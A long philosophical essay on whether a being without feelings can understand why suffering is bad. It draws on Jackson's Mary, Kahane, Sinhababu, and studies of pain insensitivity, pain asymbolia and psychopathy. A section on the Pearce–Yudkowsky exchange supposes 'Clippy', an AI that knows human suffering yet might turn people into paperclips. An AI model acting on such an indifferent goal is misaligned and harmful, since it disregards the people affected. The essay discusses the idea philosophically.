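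A philosophical Vulcan's brain, unlike that of a person with a brain injury, would have developed without affect, and it might rank options and revise the ranking in some way that human brains don't. If Damasio were right about everything, and people could not choose sensibly without bodily feelings, we would know how evolution made human beings able to choose, and we would have a good reason not to try to become more rational by getting rid of our emotions. But to rule out the Vulcan, we would also need to know that nothing except a feeling could do the same job, which studies of brain injury can't show.

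## Whether a being that cannot feel can grasp why suffering is bad

A philosophical Vulcan who chose as sensibly as anyone might still fail to understand people in pain. She could watch a man with toothache hold his jaw, snap at his children and pay a dentist to pull the tooth, and none of it would surprise her. But she has never felt anything unpleasant, so she may not see what is so bad about toothache, depending on what we mean by "see".

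### Four ways to grasp it

Suppose the Vulcan is a doctor treating a man with kidney stones. She might grasp that his suffering is bad in any of four ways:

- *Prediction*: she can foresee that he will curl up, ask for morphine and agree to surgery.
- *Use of the word*: she calls his attacks "bad", and one attack "worse" than another, whenever other doctors would.
- *Knowing what it is like*: she knows how kidney stones feel.
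- *Concern*: his suffering moves her to prevent it.

Understanding suffering can mean predicting its effects, knowing what it feels like, or caring about it, and ordinary people often do some of these without the others. A torturer may predict very well what pain will make people do, and know from experience what it feels like, but feel no concern. A two-year-old may bring her crying brother a blanket without being able to predict much about him.

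Whichever view is right, an emotionless reasoner could make predictions, since prediction takes only information and intelligence. It could also learn to use the word "bad" by studying when people use it, though perhaps it wouldn't mean what they mean. *Pro-social cognition* suggests that simple evaluative concepts such as "unpleasant" presumably require some idea of the feeling involved. If so, the doctor would use such words correctly without grasping the concepts, much as a colour-blind decorator can pick out green paint by reading the label.

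The doctor almost certainly couldn't know what kidney stones feel like. Hume thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one might be able to imagine the missing shade. Most of us do something similar with pains we haven't had, but the doctor has no similar pains to draw on.

The main positions on motivation and feeling disagree only about concern.

| View | Could an emotionless reasoner be moved to prevent suffering? |
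|---|---|
| Humean | Yes, if it has a suitable desire; understanding alone would not supply one |
| Rationalist | Yes, if it recognises that suffering gives it a reason |
| Smithies, for whom desire needs feeling | It could act to prevent suffering, but it would not want to |
| Chalmers, for whom it does not | Yes, if it judges that preventing suffering is important |

So on all of these views, the doctor might work through the night to treat a patient's kidney stones without any idea of what they feel like. A reasoner without values could not be moved to prevent suffering, because that would mean ranking one outcome above another.

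*Valence & Normativity* offers a model of how concern might be present without feeling. If someone tells you it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd, you will ask why that matters and get nowhere. Telling someone that a child is suffering would be equally pointless if the listener's brain gave the thought no negative valence. But the model requires only that the brain assign this valence, not that the listener feel it.

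### A scientist who has never felt pain

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. When she leaves the room and sees a tomato herself, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson inferred that not all facts are physical, since Mary already knew all the physical ones, though he later gave up the argument.

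Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, asks what would happen to someone in a similar position with pain. Suppose Nadia is such a person, an emotionless reasoner whose one goal is to complete the science of pain, and she has nearly finished. She knows which nerve fibres fire when a person touches a hot pan, what he will say, and how much he would pay not to touch it again. For the test to be fair, she must also never have felt grief, boredom or itching, because she might work out from those what pain is like. Then a surgeon gives her the capacity to feel, and she burns her hand.

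Kahane argues that such a person gains new *normative* knowledge (knowledge about what is good or bad or what there is reason to do). His target is *internalist* theories of reasons, on which a person's reasons depend on what she already wants or would want after thinking it through. One way to develop the argument is to start with Nadia before the operation, when she had no desire that pain would frustrate. An internalist may have to say that she had no reason to avoid pain then. When she burns her hand after the operation, she acquires a strong desire for the pain to stop. But it seems to her that she has discovered that burns were worth avoiding all along, not merely that she has acquired a new preference, like a taste for olives.

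An internalist can reply that new desires often seem like discoveries. A man who has fallen in love with a woman thinks he has discovered how wonderful she is, while his friends may think that only his desires have changed. This reply is reasonable, but it is easier to accept about love than about burns, because people who have been burned hardly ever disagree about them.

In *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, Mitchell imagines a torturer drilling into his tooth. This is bad for him partly because it damages the tooth and tends to cause fear and anxiety, but the unpleasantness of the pain also seems bad for him in itself. Nadia fully understood the damage, and she knew how fear affects a person's heart rate and plans. If she was missing something, it was what makes the unpleasantness bad apart from its effects.

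Materialists, who think that everything is physical, have tried to resist Jackson's conclusion. According to *Temperature, Color and the Brain*, they can hold that colours are properties of objects outside the head. In that case, Mary never had all the physical knowledge, because the room cut her off from some of it. This reply is harder to adapt to Nadia, because pain isn't a property of the pan. She has handled hot pans and examined burned hands, and the only thing she couldn't examine was a pain of her own.

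McGinn, in *Seeing Sensations*, describes the reverse case. Billy lives in a tank with no outer senses. He feels pain every day but has never heard of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally associate with pain. When somebody lets him out and shows him some, he learns something too. McGinn concludes that there is more to the world than sensations. A materialist might instead conclude that Nadia and Billy each knew one side of the same event. But even if pain is nothing but activity in the nervous system, Nadia might know it only from the side that doesn't show its badness.

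### Whether introspection reveals that pain is bad

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *The Feeling of Value* (2016), argues that badness is part of how some experiences feel, and that we get our concept of it from them. If she is right, Nadia would lack even the concept of badness until she burned her hand. Neil Sinhababu similarly argues that we *know* from experience that pleasure is good and pain is bad. He also holds the strict Humean view that reasoning can't produce a first desire.

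In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu begins by arguing that we should give up all our moral beliefs unless some process reliably produces true ones. He assumes that when two people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is wrong. Since people disagree widely about morality, there must be a great deal of moral error. In the *Odyssey*, for example, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem presents this as a minor event in a happy ending. When error about a subject is this common, Sinhababu argues, we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process, just as we should drop a belief on learning that it came from wishful thinking.

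Sinhababu thinks that one process does. With two further steps to cover Nadia, his answer goes roughly like this:

1. Introspection, which is looking inward at an experience to see what it is like, reliably produces true beliefs about experiences.
2. Introspection on pain produces the belief that pain is bad.
3. So this belief is reliable.
4. No other process is reliable in producing moral beliefs unless it depends on introspection.
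5. Before her operation, Nadia had no pain to introspect on.
6. So she couldn't know that pain is bad, except by relying on people who had felt it.

The first step seems safe for simple features of experience. Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* gives the example of noticing that an experience of sound has a certain volume. People may be unsure whether they are irritated or just tired, but they rarely mistake agony for comfort.

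Most of the difficulty is in the second step. When I burn my hand, I notice that the feeling is horrible and that I badly want it to stop. It isn't obvious that I also notice a moral fact. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith considers a defence that compares the goodness of pleasure to the redness of an experience of red. We can ask whether a tomato is really as red as it looks, but it makes little sense to ask whether the *experience* is really as it seems, and a defender will say the same about pleasure's goodness. Carlsmith objects that this doesn't work if value is something over and above the experience and irreducible to anything in the natural world, because acquaintance with the experience would not give us access to the extra thing.

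A defender could answer that, for an experience, being bad just is being unpleasant. If so, introspection can reveal badness. But this makes the conclusion about Nadia less interesting, because we already knew that she didn't know what unpleasantness was like. Even now that she knows it at first hand, we would still need an argument that everybody ought to prevent it.

Someone might also object that if the badness of pain is in the mind, it is only subjective. Sinhababu replies that an experience is "subjective" in the sense of being internal to the mind, but this doesn't make facts about it depend on anyone's attitudes. If Maria has a headache at noon, it is an objective fact that she has one.

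Many philosophers think that a person could feel pain without disliking it, and that such a pain would not be bad in itself. This seems to suggest that pain is bad only because people dislike it. In *Pain, dislike and experience*, Kahane (2009) argues that this doesn't follow, and that pain may still be bad because of how it feels.

If pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes it, and disliking something is just being strongly against it, then even before her operation Nadia could understand why pain is bad. She had a goal of her own and knew what it was for something to get in its way. But having a goal wouldn't help her understand if pain is bad because of how it feels.

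The fourth step is the most controversial, because it dismisses nearly everything people believe about fairness, loyalty and rights. Love of All Wisdom's *Is pleasure the only intrinsic good* (2009) summarises an early version of the paper, in which Sinhababu traced moral judgments to introspection and *emotional perception*, and held that most ordinary moral beliefs come from the second. A being without affect would have neither, so if Sinhababu is right, it would have to get all its moral beliefs from other people. Rationalists such as Nagel deny this, because they think we can work out what matters by reasoning.

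### Pearce and his critics on Clippy

HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects comments made on LessWrong by David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. Pearce objected to a guide to decision theory that used a woman choosing a hamburger as a model of rational choice. He said she was not fully rational because she ignored the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. The discussion soon turned to "Clippy", the forum's name for a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. Unlike Nadia, whose only goal was to complete a science, Clippy has a goal that would lead it to hurt people.

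Pearce argued that a mind without pleasure or pain is ignorant of "a fundamental feature of the natural world", and so isn't superintelligent. He said that understanding what it is like to be a bat requires knowing how echolocation feels, not just modelling the bat's behaviour. Similarly, Clippy could predict what people in agony do and still not understand agony. He also claimed that a mind that did understand agony could not be indifferent to it, because "being disturbing is intrinsic to the experience itself".

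Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, rejected both claims. He said Clippy could know exactly how Pearce's brain represents happiness and why Pearce writes papers about it, and that nothing Pearce did would surprise it. If Clippy doesn't "know" happiness because it doesn't feel drawn to happiness, he argued, then by the same standard Pearce doesn't know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser, because he doesn't feel compelled to make paperclips.

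Pearce answered that nobody had given him evidence that an experience of "clippiness" could exist. If it did, he said, people would be ignorant of it, and they could fix that by adding the right module to their brains. This answer is consistent, but it concedes a lot. A person with both modules would feel drawn to both bliss and paperclips, and Pearce admitted that he didn't know how she would choose. If knowing both experiences doesn't settle what to do, knowing only one may not settle it either.

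The two sides also disagreed about why agony seems bad. Yudkowsky thought that a mind mistakes its own instruction to pursue something for a quality of the thing. *Valence & Normativity* describes a similar mistake, in which a man who likes the moon feels that coolness belongs to the moon, though the liking is only in his brain. Pearce accepted this about paperclips. He said that blocking the right chemicals in the brain of a man who worships paperclips would let him see that their value was never in the paperclips. But he argued that agony can't involve this mistake because it isn't about anything outside the mind. He is right that agony differs from the moon in this way. His critics could still say that the badness is an instruction the brain attaches to one of its own states. If so, Clippy could read the instruction without having to follow it.

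Pearce compared Clippy with someone building a perpetual motion machine. If the inventor grasped the second law of thermodynamics, he would stop, and if unbearable agony consumed Clippy, it would stop too. The comparison doesn't work, because the inventor wants a machine that runs, and he learns from the law that he won't get one. Learning about agony doesn't give Clippy any reason to expect fewer paperclips. Clippy probably would stop if it were in agony *itself*, at least if agony had the same effects in Clippy as in people. But it would stop because it was in pain, and a dentist can know a good deal about his patient's pain without feeling it.

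Pearce's better example is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel on their own bodies the touches they see on someone else's. He thought that people with this condition could not run a slaughterhouse, and that a mind that represented every creature's feelings as though they were its own would never hurt anyone for no reason. He may well be right, but such a mind would feel other creatures' pains as well as know about them, and it would be surprising if feeling them didn't affect what it did. Pearce admitted that a psychopath can predict other people very well and know that his victims suffer, but called him deluded because he acts as if he were the centre of the universe.

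Another participant pointed out that Clippy might contain real suffering, because to predict a person in enough detail it might have to run a copy of her, and the copy might suffer. Somebody else replied that this would change nothing unless the copy influenced Clippy's plans. If that is right, even knowing what suffering is like doesn't guarantee concern, since the part of a mind that knows may have no control over what the mind does.

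Pearce seems right that Clippy could lack insight into what it does to people, though it also seems, as his critics argued, that it could function without that insight. The two sides nearly agreed about the machine itself, since Pearce allowed that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn people into paperclips without any such insight. Much of their dispute was about whether the words "understanding" and "rational" apply to such a machine.

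### A skill and not a fact

The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow gave the best-known reason to think that Mary doesn't learn any new fact. On their *ability hypothesis*, knowing what an experience is like is a kind of know-how. When Mary sees the tomato, she gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. Similarly, a woman who has read every book on cycling gains an ability when she first keeps her balance, but she doesn't learn a new fact about bicycles.

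If this is right, Nadia already knew every fact about burns, and the operation only gave her new skills. She can now recall the burn a week later and recognise the feeling when she touches an iron. Her predictions of other people's behaviour have not improved, since they were already as good as they could be. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that knowing something means being able to rule out some ways the world might be.

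One objection is that Nadia also seems to learn *why* people go to such lengths to avoid burns, even though she could already explain every movement they made, down to the individual nerve cells. Defenders of the ability hypothesis can say that she has only become able to imagine being motivated in that way, and that this makes the explanation she already had more vivid. Some people will think this misdescribes what happens to her, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement.

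Even if Nadia lacked only a skill, she may have needed it. Suppose a hospital can afford to treat either a year of severe itching or a week of severe toothache, and someone must decide which is worse. Most people would try to imagine both. Before her operation, Nadia would have had to look up what patients who had experienced both said. With good records, she might have done better than the people who imagined it, because imagination is unreliable about long periods. But she could not have checked the patients' answers by the method they had used to reach them.

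### Learning it from other people

We know many things only because other people have told us. Maria, for example, knows that a certain mushroom is deadly without having tried it. Nadia can likewise ask ten thousand people about their worst pains. If nearly all of them say the pain was terrible and that they would give up a great deal to avoid another hour of it, she has excellent evidence that pain is bad for the people who have it.

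Nadia's witnesses will disagree about morality, but mostly about revenge, sex, slavery and so on. Hardly anybody says that his own agony was fine, so Sinhababu's argument from disagreement seems not to undermine this evidence. Pearce thinks that masochists, an apparent exception, support the rule. He says that painful treatment in certain rituals releases the brain's own opioids, and that masochists wouldn't enjoy it if a drug blocked these opioids.

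Testimony that pain is bad has to come originally from somebody who has felt pain. Emotionless reasoners on a planet where nobody had ever felt anything could develop all of our mathematics, but if the argument from introspection is right, they could not discover that pain is bad.

A second worry is that Nadia may be repeating a word she doesn't understand. Her goals matter here, because they let her know what it is to want to finish an experiment, have the equipment break, and judge the day a failure. She could infer that pain is like having one's most urgent goal frustrated every second, while being unable to think about anything else. This leaves out how pain feels, but it gives her much more understanding than the colour-blind decorator has. A reasoner without values couldn't draw the comparison from its own case, because nothing has ever gone well or badly by its own standards, and it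 would know that such standards exist only because other people say so.

### Bad for the sufferer and a reason for me

Suppose Nadia knows that pain is bad for whoever has it, whether she learned this from her burn or from her ten thousand witnesses. She may still ask what this has to do with her.

Small children seem to understand that what is good for one individual may not be good for another. *Pro-social cognition* gives the example of getting wet, which is unpleasant for most of us but presumably not for a frog. But a child can know that rain is bad for her sister without seeing this as a reason to share her umbrella. More generally, *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* uses Hume's principle that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" to argue that the presence of somebody's pain doesn't in itself imply that I should do anything about it.

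A torturer chooses the drill because he understands that the pain will be terrible for his victim. So a person can fully grasp that suffering is bad for the sufferer and have no wish to prevent it. Nagel would say that the torturer has a reason to stop and fails to recognise it. If Nagel is right, the torturer can fail to recognise that reason even though he knows what pain is like, and feeling more pain himself may not help.

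So the argument from introspection can't by itself show that someone who learns that pain is bad will care about it. Sinhababu seems to accept this. As a Humean, he presumably thinks that the belief that pain is bad doesn't motivate anyone who lacks a suitable desire. In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, he also resists the common assumption that ethics is basically about what each of us has reason to do. He objects that such norms aren't empirically accessible, whereas he thinks the goodness of pleasure is. Nadia could therefore make a moral discovery when she burned her hand, and go back to her science without any interest in other people's burns.

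### Comparing moral and mathematical knowledge

An emotionless reasoner can apparently fully understand Euclid's proof about primes. Perhaps it can understand why suffering is bad in the same way, if Chalmers was right to tell Smithies that value judgments are no worse off than mathematical beliefs. Without feeling anything, Nadia could take "suffering is bad" as an axiom, as she does "every number has a successor", and work out from it that hospitals should use anaesthetics.

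*Valence & Normativity* denies that the two cases are alike. If an agent is disposed to like certain axioms and whatever follows from them, there is a definite answer to which mathematical statements it will end up liking. Moral reflection is messier, because when people come to like a way of thinking, it changes the rules for their later thinking. Imagine a woman who eats pork but is horrified by cruelty to dogs. From that same starting point, she may give up pork if she first comes to admire consistency, or keep both attitudes and stop worrying if she first comes to admire people who trust their instincts. Byrnes adds that people's innate drives, such as compassion and the desire for revenge, differ in strength, so two people might reflect forever and still reach different conclusions.

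This comparison isn't quite fair, because in mathematics it looks at what follows from fixed axioms, while in ethics it looks at how the axioms are chosen. If Nadia fixed her moral axioms, for instance that only suffering is bad and that twice as much suffering is twice as bad, their consequences would be as definite as those of arithmetic. Mathematicians might also reach different conclusions if they had to choose their axioms by reflecting on what they found plausible.

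Sinhababu thinks that his argument from disagreement doesn't threaten mathematics, because people disagree less about mathematics than about morality. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues that mathematicians mostly agree about what follows from the standard axioms, but that there is serious disagreement about whether the axioms are *true*. Some people reject the axiom of choice, for example, which is the claim that given any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Disagreement therefore doesn't clearly separate mathematics from morality.

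For Clarke-Doane, the real difference appears when we stop insisting that only one set of axioms is right. Given a line and a point not on it, Euclid's geometry has exactly one line through the point that never meets the first, while hyperbolic geometry, which is also consistent, has infinitely many. As pure mathematics, the two need not conflict, because each is true of its own kind of space. A *pluralist* extends this to all consistent axioms and thinks that once we know what follows in each system, there is no further question of which is correct, only of which is useful.

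Suppose we try this with ethics. Let "bad₁" apply to suffering and "bad₂" only to a shortage of paperclips. Nadia can work out everything that follows in both systems. She may learn that closing a hospital to build a paperclip factory would be bad₁ and not bad₂. But if she has to vote on the closure, she still has to decide which kind of badness to avoid, and the pluralist's answer that each system is correct about its own subject doesn't help her do that.

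This seems to best explain why a perfect mathematician might still miss something about suffering. She could explore every mathematical system without siding with one, but she has to do something about suffering, even if it is only to abstain, and she can't choose what to do by deduction alone. Yet people who can feel are not obviously better able to *prove* that badness₁ is the one to avoid. Nadia won't wonder which system to apply to her own pain when her hand is on the pan, but the vote is about other people's pain.

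Talk about values can hide this difference between them and mathematics. *The authority and politics of epiphanic experience* points out that a pupil who says that 2 + 3 = 5 "for us" has misunderstood arithmetic. Somebody who says that torture is bad "for us" also seems to have misunderstood something. On the paper's interpretation of Bernard Williams, values may depend on people's motives even though it is essential to values that people deny this when they deliberate. If that is right, "suffering is bad" may sound as absolute as a sum, but that isn't good evidence that it holds for every possible mind.

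### What a realist and an anti-realist would say is missing

Moral realists think suffering would be bad whatever anyone felt or preferred, so an emotionless reasoner either knows this fact or doesn't. They disagree about how it could find out. A realist who relies on introspection will say that the reasoner lacks first-hand evidence and has to trust people who have suffered. A rationalist realist will say that it could work out the truth by thinking, as it does in mathematics, and lacks only the knowledge of what suffering is like. If the reasoner knew that suffering was bad and did nothing, the rationalist would call it irrational, while Sinhababu, a realist and a Humean, would say it had no relevant desire.

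An anti-realist thinks there is no such independent fact, so the reasoner can't be ignorant of it. The reasoner still doesn't know what suffering is like or, if the ability hypothesis is true, lacks a skill. The anti-realist's remaining question is whether the reasoner cares. Yudkowsky's position is similar, although he thinks some moral claims are true. He thinks "bad" refers to a definite standard that people happen to care about, and that Clippy could correctly apply this standard to everything it did and still go on making paperclips.

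Some anti-realists go further and hold that to judge something bad just *is* to be against it. On their view, Clippy would be like an atheist guide who always tells visitors correctly which parts of a temple are holy, without believing that anything is holy. The doctor who works through the night on a stranger's kidney stones is against suffering in every way that affects what she does, so she would count as judging it bad, even though she has never felt any.

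## What people who lack pain or concern understand about harm

Some people have never felt bodily pain, and a few of them have taken part in experiments on how well they understand other people's pain. Psychologists have also studied patients who say they feel pain but don't mind it, and people who mind their own pain but seem indifferent to everyone else's. They all have feelings and goals, so none of them lacks all emotion or all values. But each lacks something that the Vulcan doctor also lacks, and we can ask how much that lack would limit her understanding of harm.

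### Judging a pain one has never had

According to one theory, we understand other people's pain by partly re-creating it in ourselves. If so, people who have never felt pain should understand it badly. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) by studying people with congenital insensitivity to pain. According to The Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the twelve patients had a rare inherited disorder of the small nerve fibres that usually carry pain signals, and had felt no pain anywhere in their bodies since birth. They didn't grimace or pull away when examiners pinched them, gave them long pinpricks or applied heat of 50 degrees.

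The patients and healthy people rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much various things would hurt somebody else, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings were similar to those of the healthy people. The patients were also about as likely to see pain in the faces of people who were suffering.

The patients did worse with video clips of accidents in which they couldn't see the victim's face or hear a cry, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar. Their ratings were lower on average and varied more between patients. They also found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

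The patients could have learned from other people that dental drilling hurts. But nobody tells us how much it hurts to land on our backs from a particular height. Most of us probably guess from our own falls, and the patients' falls would mislead them. A man who has walked home on a broken ankle without discomfort has some reason to think broken ankles aren't so bad. An emotionless reasoner with good records of other people's injuries might not make this mistake.

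Danziger and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure how readily each person shares other people's feelings. The patients scored about as high as the healthy group. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but healthy people showed no such link. A natural explanation is that healthy people can rely on their memories of pain, while the patients have to rely on their general sympathy for others. With only twelve patients, though, the correlation is weak evidence.

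A 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger and other colleagues gives this explanation some support. The British Psychological Society reports that empathy scores were related to activity in regions used to take another person's perspective in the patients, but not in the comparison group. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, seeing pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both groups. The review associates these regions with the emotional side of empathy. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* states that people with this condition feel distress when they see images of bodily damage.

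So a person can be concerned about a kind of pain she has never had. But the patients' concern seems to involve other feelings, and they feel grief and disappointment like anyone else. In their 2006 paper, Danziger and colleagues contrast their patients with the hero of Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, who is born unable to feel pain and becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. This fictional surgeon resembles the Vulcan doctor more than the patients do.

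### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who lacks pain, also appears to lack anxiety. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case without naming her. Her doctors became curious when, at 66, she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that usually hurts a great deal. She had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh. Very hot chillies gave her a "pleasant glow" in the mouth. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

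She has two genetic changes that seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more of it than other people's. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic.

Cameron therefore has ordinary positive feelings and very few negative ones, though morphine once gave her severe nausea for two days. Her pleasures give her an advantage over Nadia, the scientist who had never felt anything, because she knows what it is for an experience to be good in itself and can think of agony as the opposite. Nadia could compare agony only with having her goals frustrated.

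Cameron also has good reason to avoid burns, because they damage her hands as much as anyone's, but she notices them late. Her hip had degenerated severely without hurting her before it was replaced. But Habib and colleagues were looking for new painkillers and didn't test how well she judges other people's pain, so her case provides little evidence about whether concern for others requires having suffered.

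### Feeling pain without minding it

*Pain asymbolia* is a rare result of brain damage in which people seem to feel pain without being bothered by it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in 1928. One of their patients laughed when they hurt her hand, said that it hurt, and held the hand out for more. A patient in a later study said of a painful stimulus, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

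Griffith and Kind review the evidence on pain asymbolia in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (2023). The most careful study, by Berthier and colleagues in 1988, included six patients who were alert and had no dementia. When the experimenters pricked them, bent their joints too far and squeezed their Achilles tendons, the patients hardly flinched and never got angry, and some laughed. Three of them also said when an electric current first became painful and when they could no longer stand it. They first called it painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference Berthier's group didn't consider significant. But the gap between these two points was over 600 per cent greater than in healthy people.

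The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that ordinary pain has several parts, and that patients with pain asymbolia keep the sensation but lose its painfulness. Aydede's review of Grahek's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* explains the title as meaning that these patients feel pain but aren't in pain. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, thinks Grahek misdescribes them. He thinks they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, and that their indifference doesn't show anything about what pain itself is like.

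Klein's view better explains how the patients reacted to threats. They barely responded when Berthier's group pretended to punch them or brought needles towards their eyes, neither of which hurts. Grahek could say that people fear a needle only because they expect it to hurt, but most of us would also worry about losing an eye. Griffith and Kind report a compromise from the philosopher David Bain, who thinks the patients have lost both the painfulness and the capacity to care about it.

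The dispute matters for the Vulcan doctor because Pearce claims that nobody who understood agony could be indifferent to it. If Klein is right, a person can have a painful experience, know exactly what it is like, and not care that it is happening to her. Pearce's claim would then be false even about one's own pain. If Grahek is right, Pearce can say that the patients don't feel anything agonising, so they aren't counterexamples to his claim.

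Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients feel pain at all. When Schilder and Stengel asked one woman a leading question, "Did that hurt?", she replied that it did, but that she didn't know what it was and that perhaps her heart hurt. Many of the patients also had trouble understanding or producing language. In a 1948 study, two patients repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood.

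These are good reasons not to rely on any single remark, but they don't rule out that some patients felt pain. Griffith and Kind accept that a few patients had little or no language disorder, and someone whose pain had changed completely might well struggle to describe it. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?*, trace part of the disagreement to two medical traditions. German doctors tended to look for one specific deficit, and French doctors for a broader syndrome. The patients' other problems are less surprising if asymbolia belongs to a broader syndrome.

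### Moral rules and conventional rules

People with *psychopathy*, a personality disorder, feel and mind their own pain. But they show little guilt or empathy, have shallow emotions and often manipulate others. If understanding why suffering is bad depends on sharing other people's feelings, we would expect them to understand it poorly.

The best-known evidence on what psychopaths understand about harm comes from a test first used on children. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that by the age of three, children distinguish rules that depend on an authority from rules that don't. They say it is fine to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but wrong to pull someone's hair whatever the teacher says. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a test of this kind to a small group of psychopaths, who didn't reliably make the distinction. Blair's explanation was that, because they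 lacked empathy, they didn't see a victim's suffering as a reason, independent of any rule, not to hurt him.

But their mistake was unexpected, because Blair's psychopaths tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, no matter who allowed it. People who don't see what is wrong with hurting others should say that pulling hair is fine if the teacher allows it. The psychopaths may have been trying to make a good impression, which offenders in an institution have obvious reasons to do.

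Suppose Dan, a prisoner, reads about eight moral violations and eight conventional ones. He knows the difference, but he wants the examiner to think well of him, so he says that all sixteen acts would be wrong even if they were allowed. On Blair's version of the test, he gets the same score as a man who can't tell the two kinds apart. In a forced-choice version, the examiner tells him that some of the acts are wrong only because of a rule and has him sort them into two groups. Since he can no longer make a good impression by condemning everything, he has to use what he knows about the difference.

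In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced-choice test of whether they could tell what is morally wrong. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, but his IQ and some particular traits did. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that we don't have enough data to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

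Blair's test asked for people's own opinions and couldn't distinguish honest answers from faked ones. The forced-choice test avoids that problem, but Dan could pass it by knowing how *other people* classify hair-pulling and talking in class, whatever he thinks himself. So its result is good evidence that psychopaths can use the word "wrong" correctly, and weaker evidence that they think anything is wrong.

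### Knowing and not caring

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men responded to moral dilemmas. Each man read 21 stories in which harming one person would bring about a greater good, and said whether he would do it. In some stories he could flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In others he had to push a man to his death. All three groups were less willing to cause harm with their own hands, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. Unlike the other men, the psychopaths showed no rise in stress hormones in a stressful situation, so Cima and colleagues inferred that normal moral judgment doesn't depend on normal emotion.

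Fourteen psychopaths are too few to rule out a moderate difference from the comparison groups. In eight of the eleven dilemmas in which the harm would benefit others, the psychopaths were on average more willing to cause it than the comparison groups were. The dilemmas also didn't measure whether the men cared, so the title's claim that they don't care rests on their crimes and their flat emotions.

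The wording of the question matters too. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you…?", which is about what people would do, not what they think is right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both what they would do and what was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they *would* sacrifice someone, but no more likely to say that it was *acceptable*. This result fits the slogan "they know but don't care" better than that of Cima and colleagues, because it separates judgment from choice. But probably few of the students were clinical psychopaths.

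Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas like the trolley stories, and at 0.10 with unusual reasoning about problems like the stolen drug that Elliot had to consider. Squared, these correlations mean that psychopathy accounts for about 2.6 per cent of the differences between people on the first kind of test and 1 per cent on the second. Even the larger figure may not reflect ignorance, because an "unusual" answer to a dilemma meant being readier to harm one person to save several, which many utilitarians think is right. Marshall and colleagues didn't include the tests on moral and conventional rules.

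A small overall correlation can also hide larger effects that cancel out. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, total psychopathy scores had no meaningful relation to moral decisions, but separate parts of psychopathy were related to them in different ways. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The answers of people high in psychopathy seemed to reflect both a different understanding of what society accepts and different personal standards. So neither a lack of knowledge nor a lack of concern seems to be the full explanation.

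*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) suggests that most researchers have asked about the wrong kind of harm. In its three studies, psychopathy hardly affected people's judgments about physically hurting someone, but it did impair their judgments about frightening someone. Many psychologists think that psychopaths feel little fear. If so, the result resembles that of people without pain watching the accidents, since both groups underrated a harm they had little experience of. But someone could also know how unpleasant fear is and still call it acceptable to frighten people because he doesn't mind doing so.

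### Kennett's argument from autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths indifferent to morality. Autistic people often find it hard to work out what others are feeling, yet many of them are very conscientious. Kennett thinks they act out of a concern to do what there is reason to do, and that psychopaths lack this concern. She takes this to support Kant's view of morality over Hume's.

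Suppose Tom, who is autistic, reads a letter on a colleague's desk and doesn't notice that she is upset. When she tells him, he is sorry. He works out that he had no more right to read her letter than she has to read his, and he never does it again. A psychopath might notice her distress immediately and use it to get a favour from her. Unlike the psychopath, Tom treats her feelings as a reason not to upset her, although he is slower to understand them.

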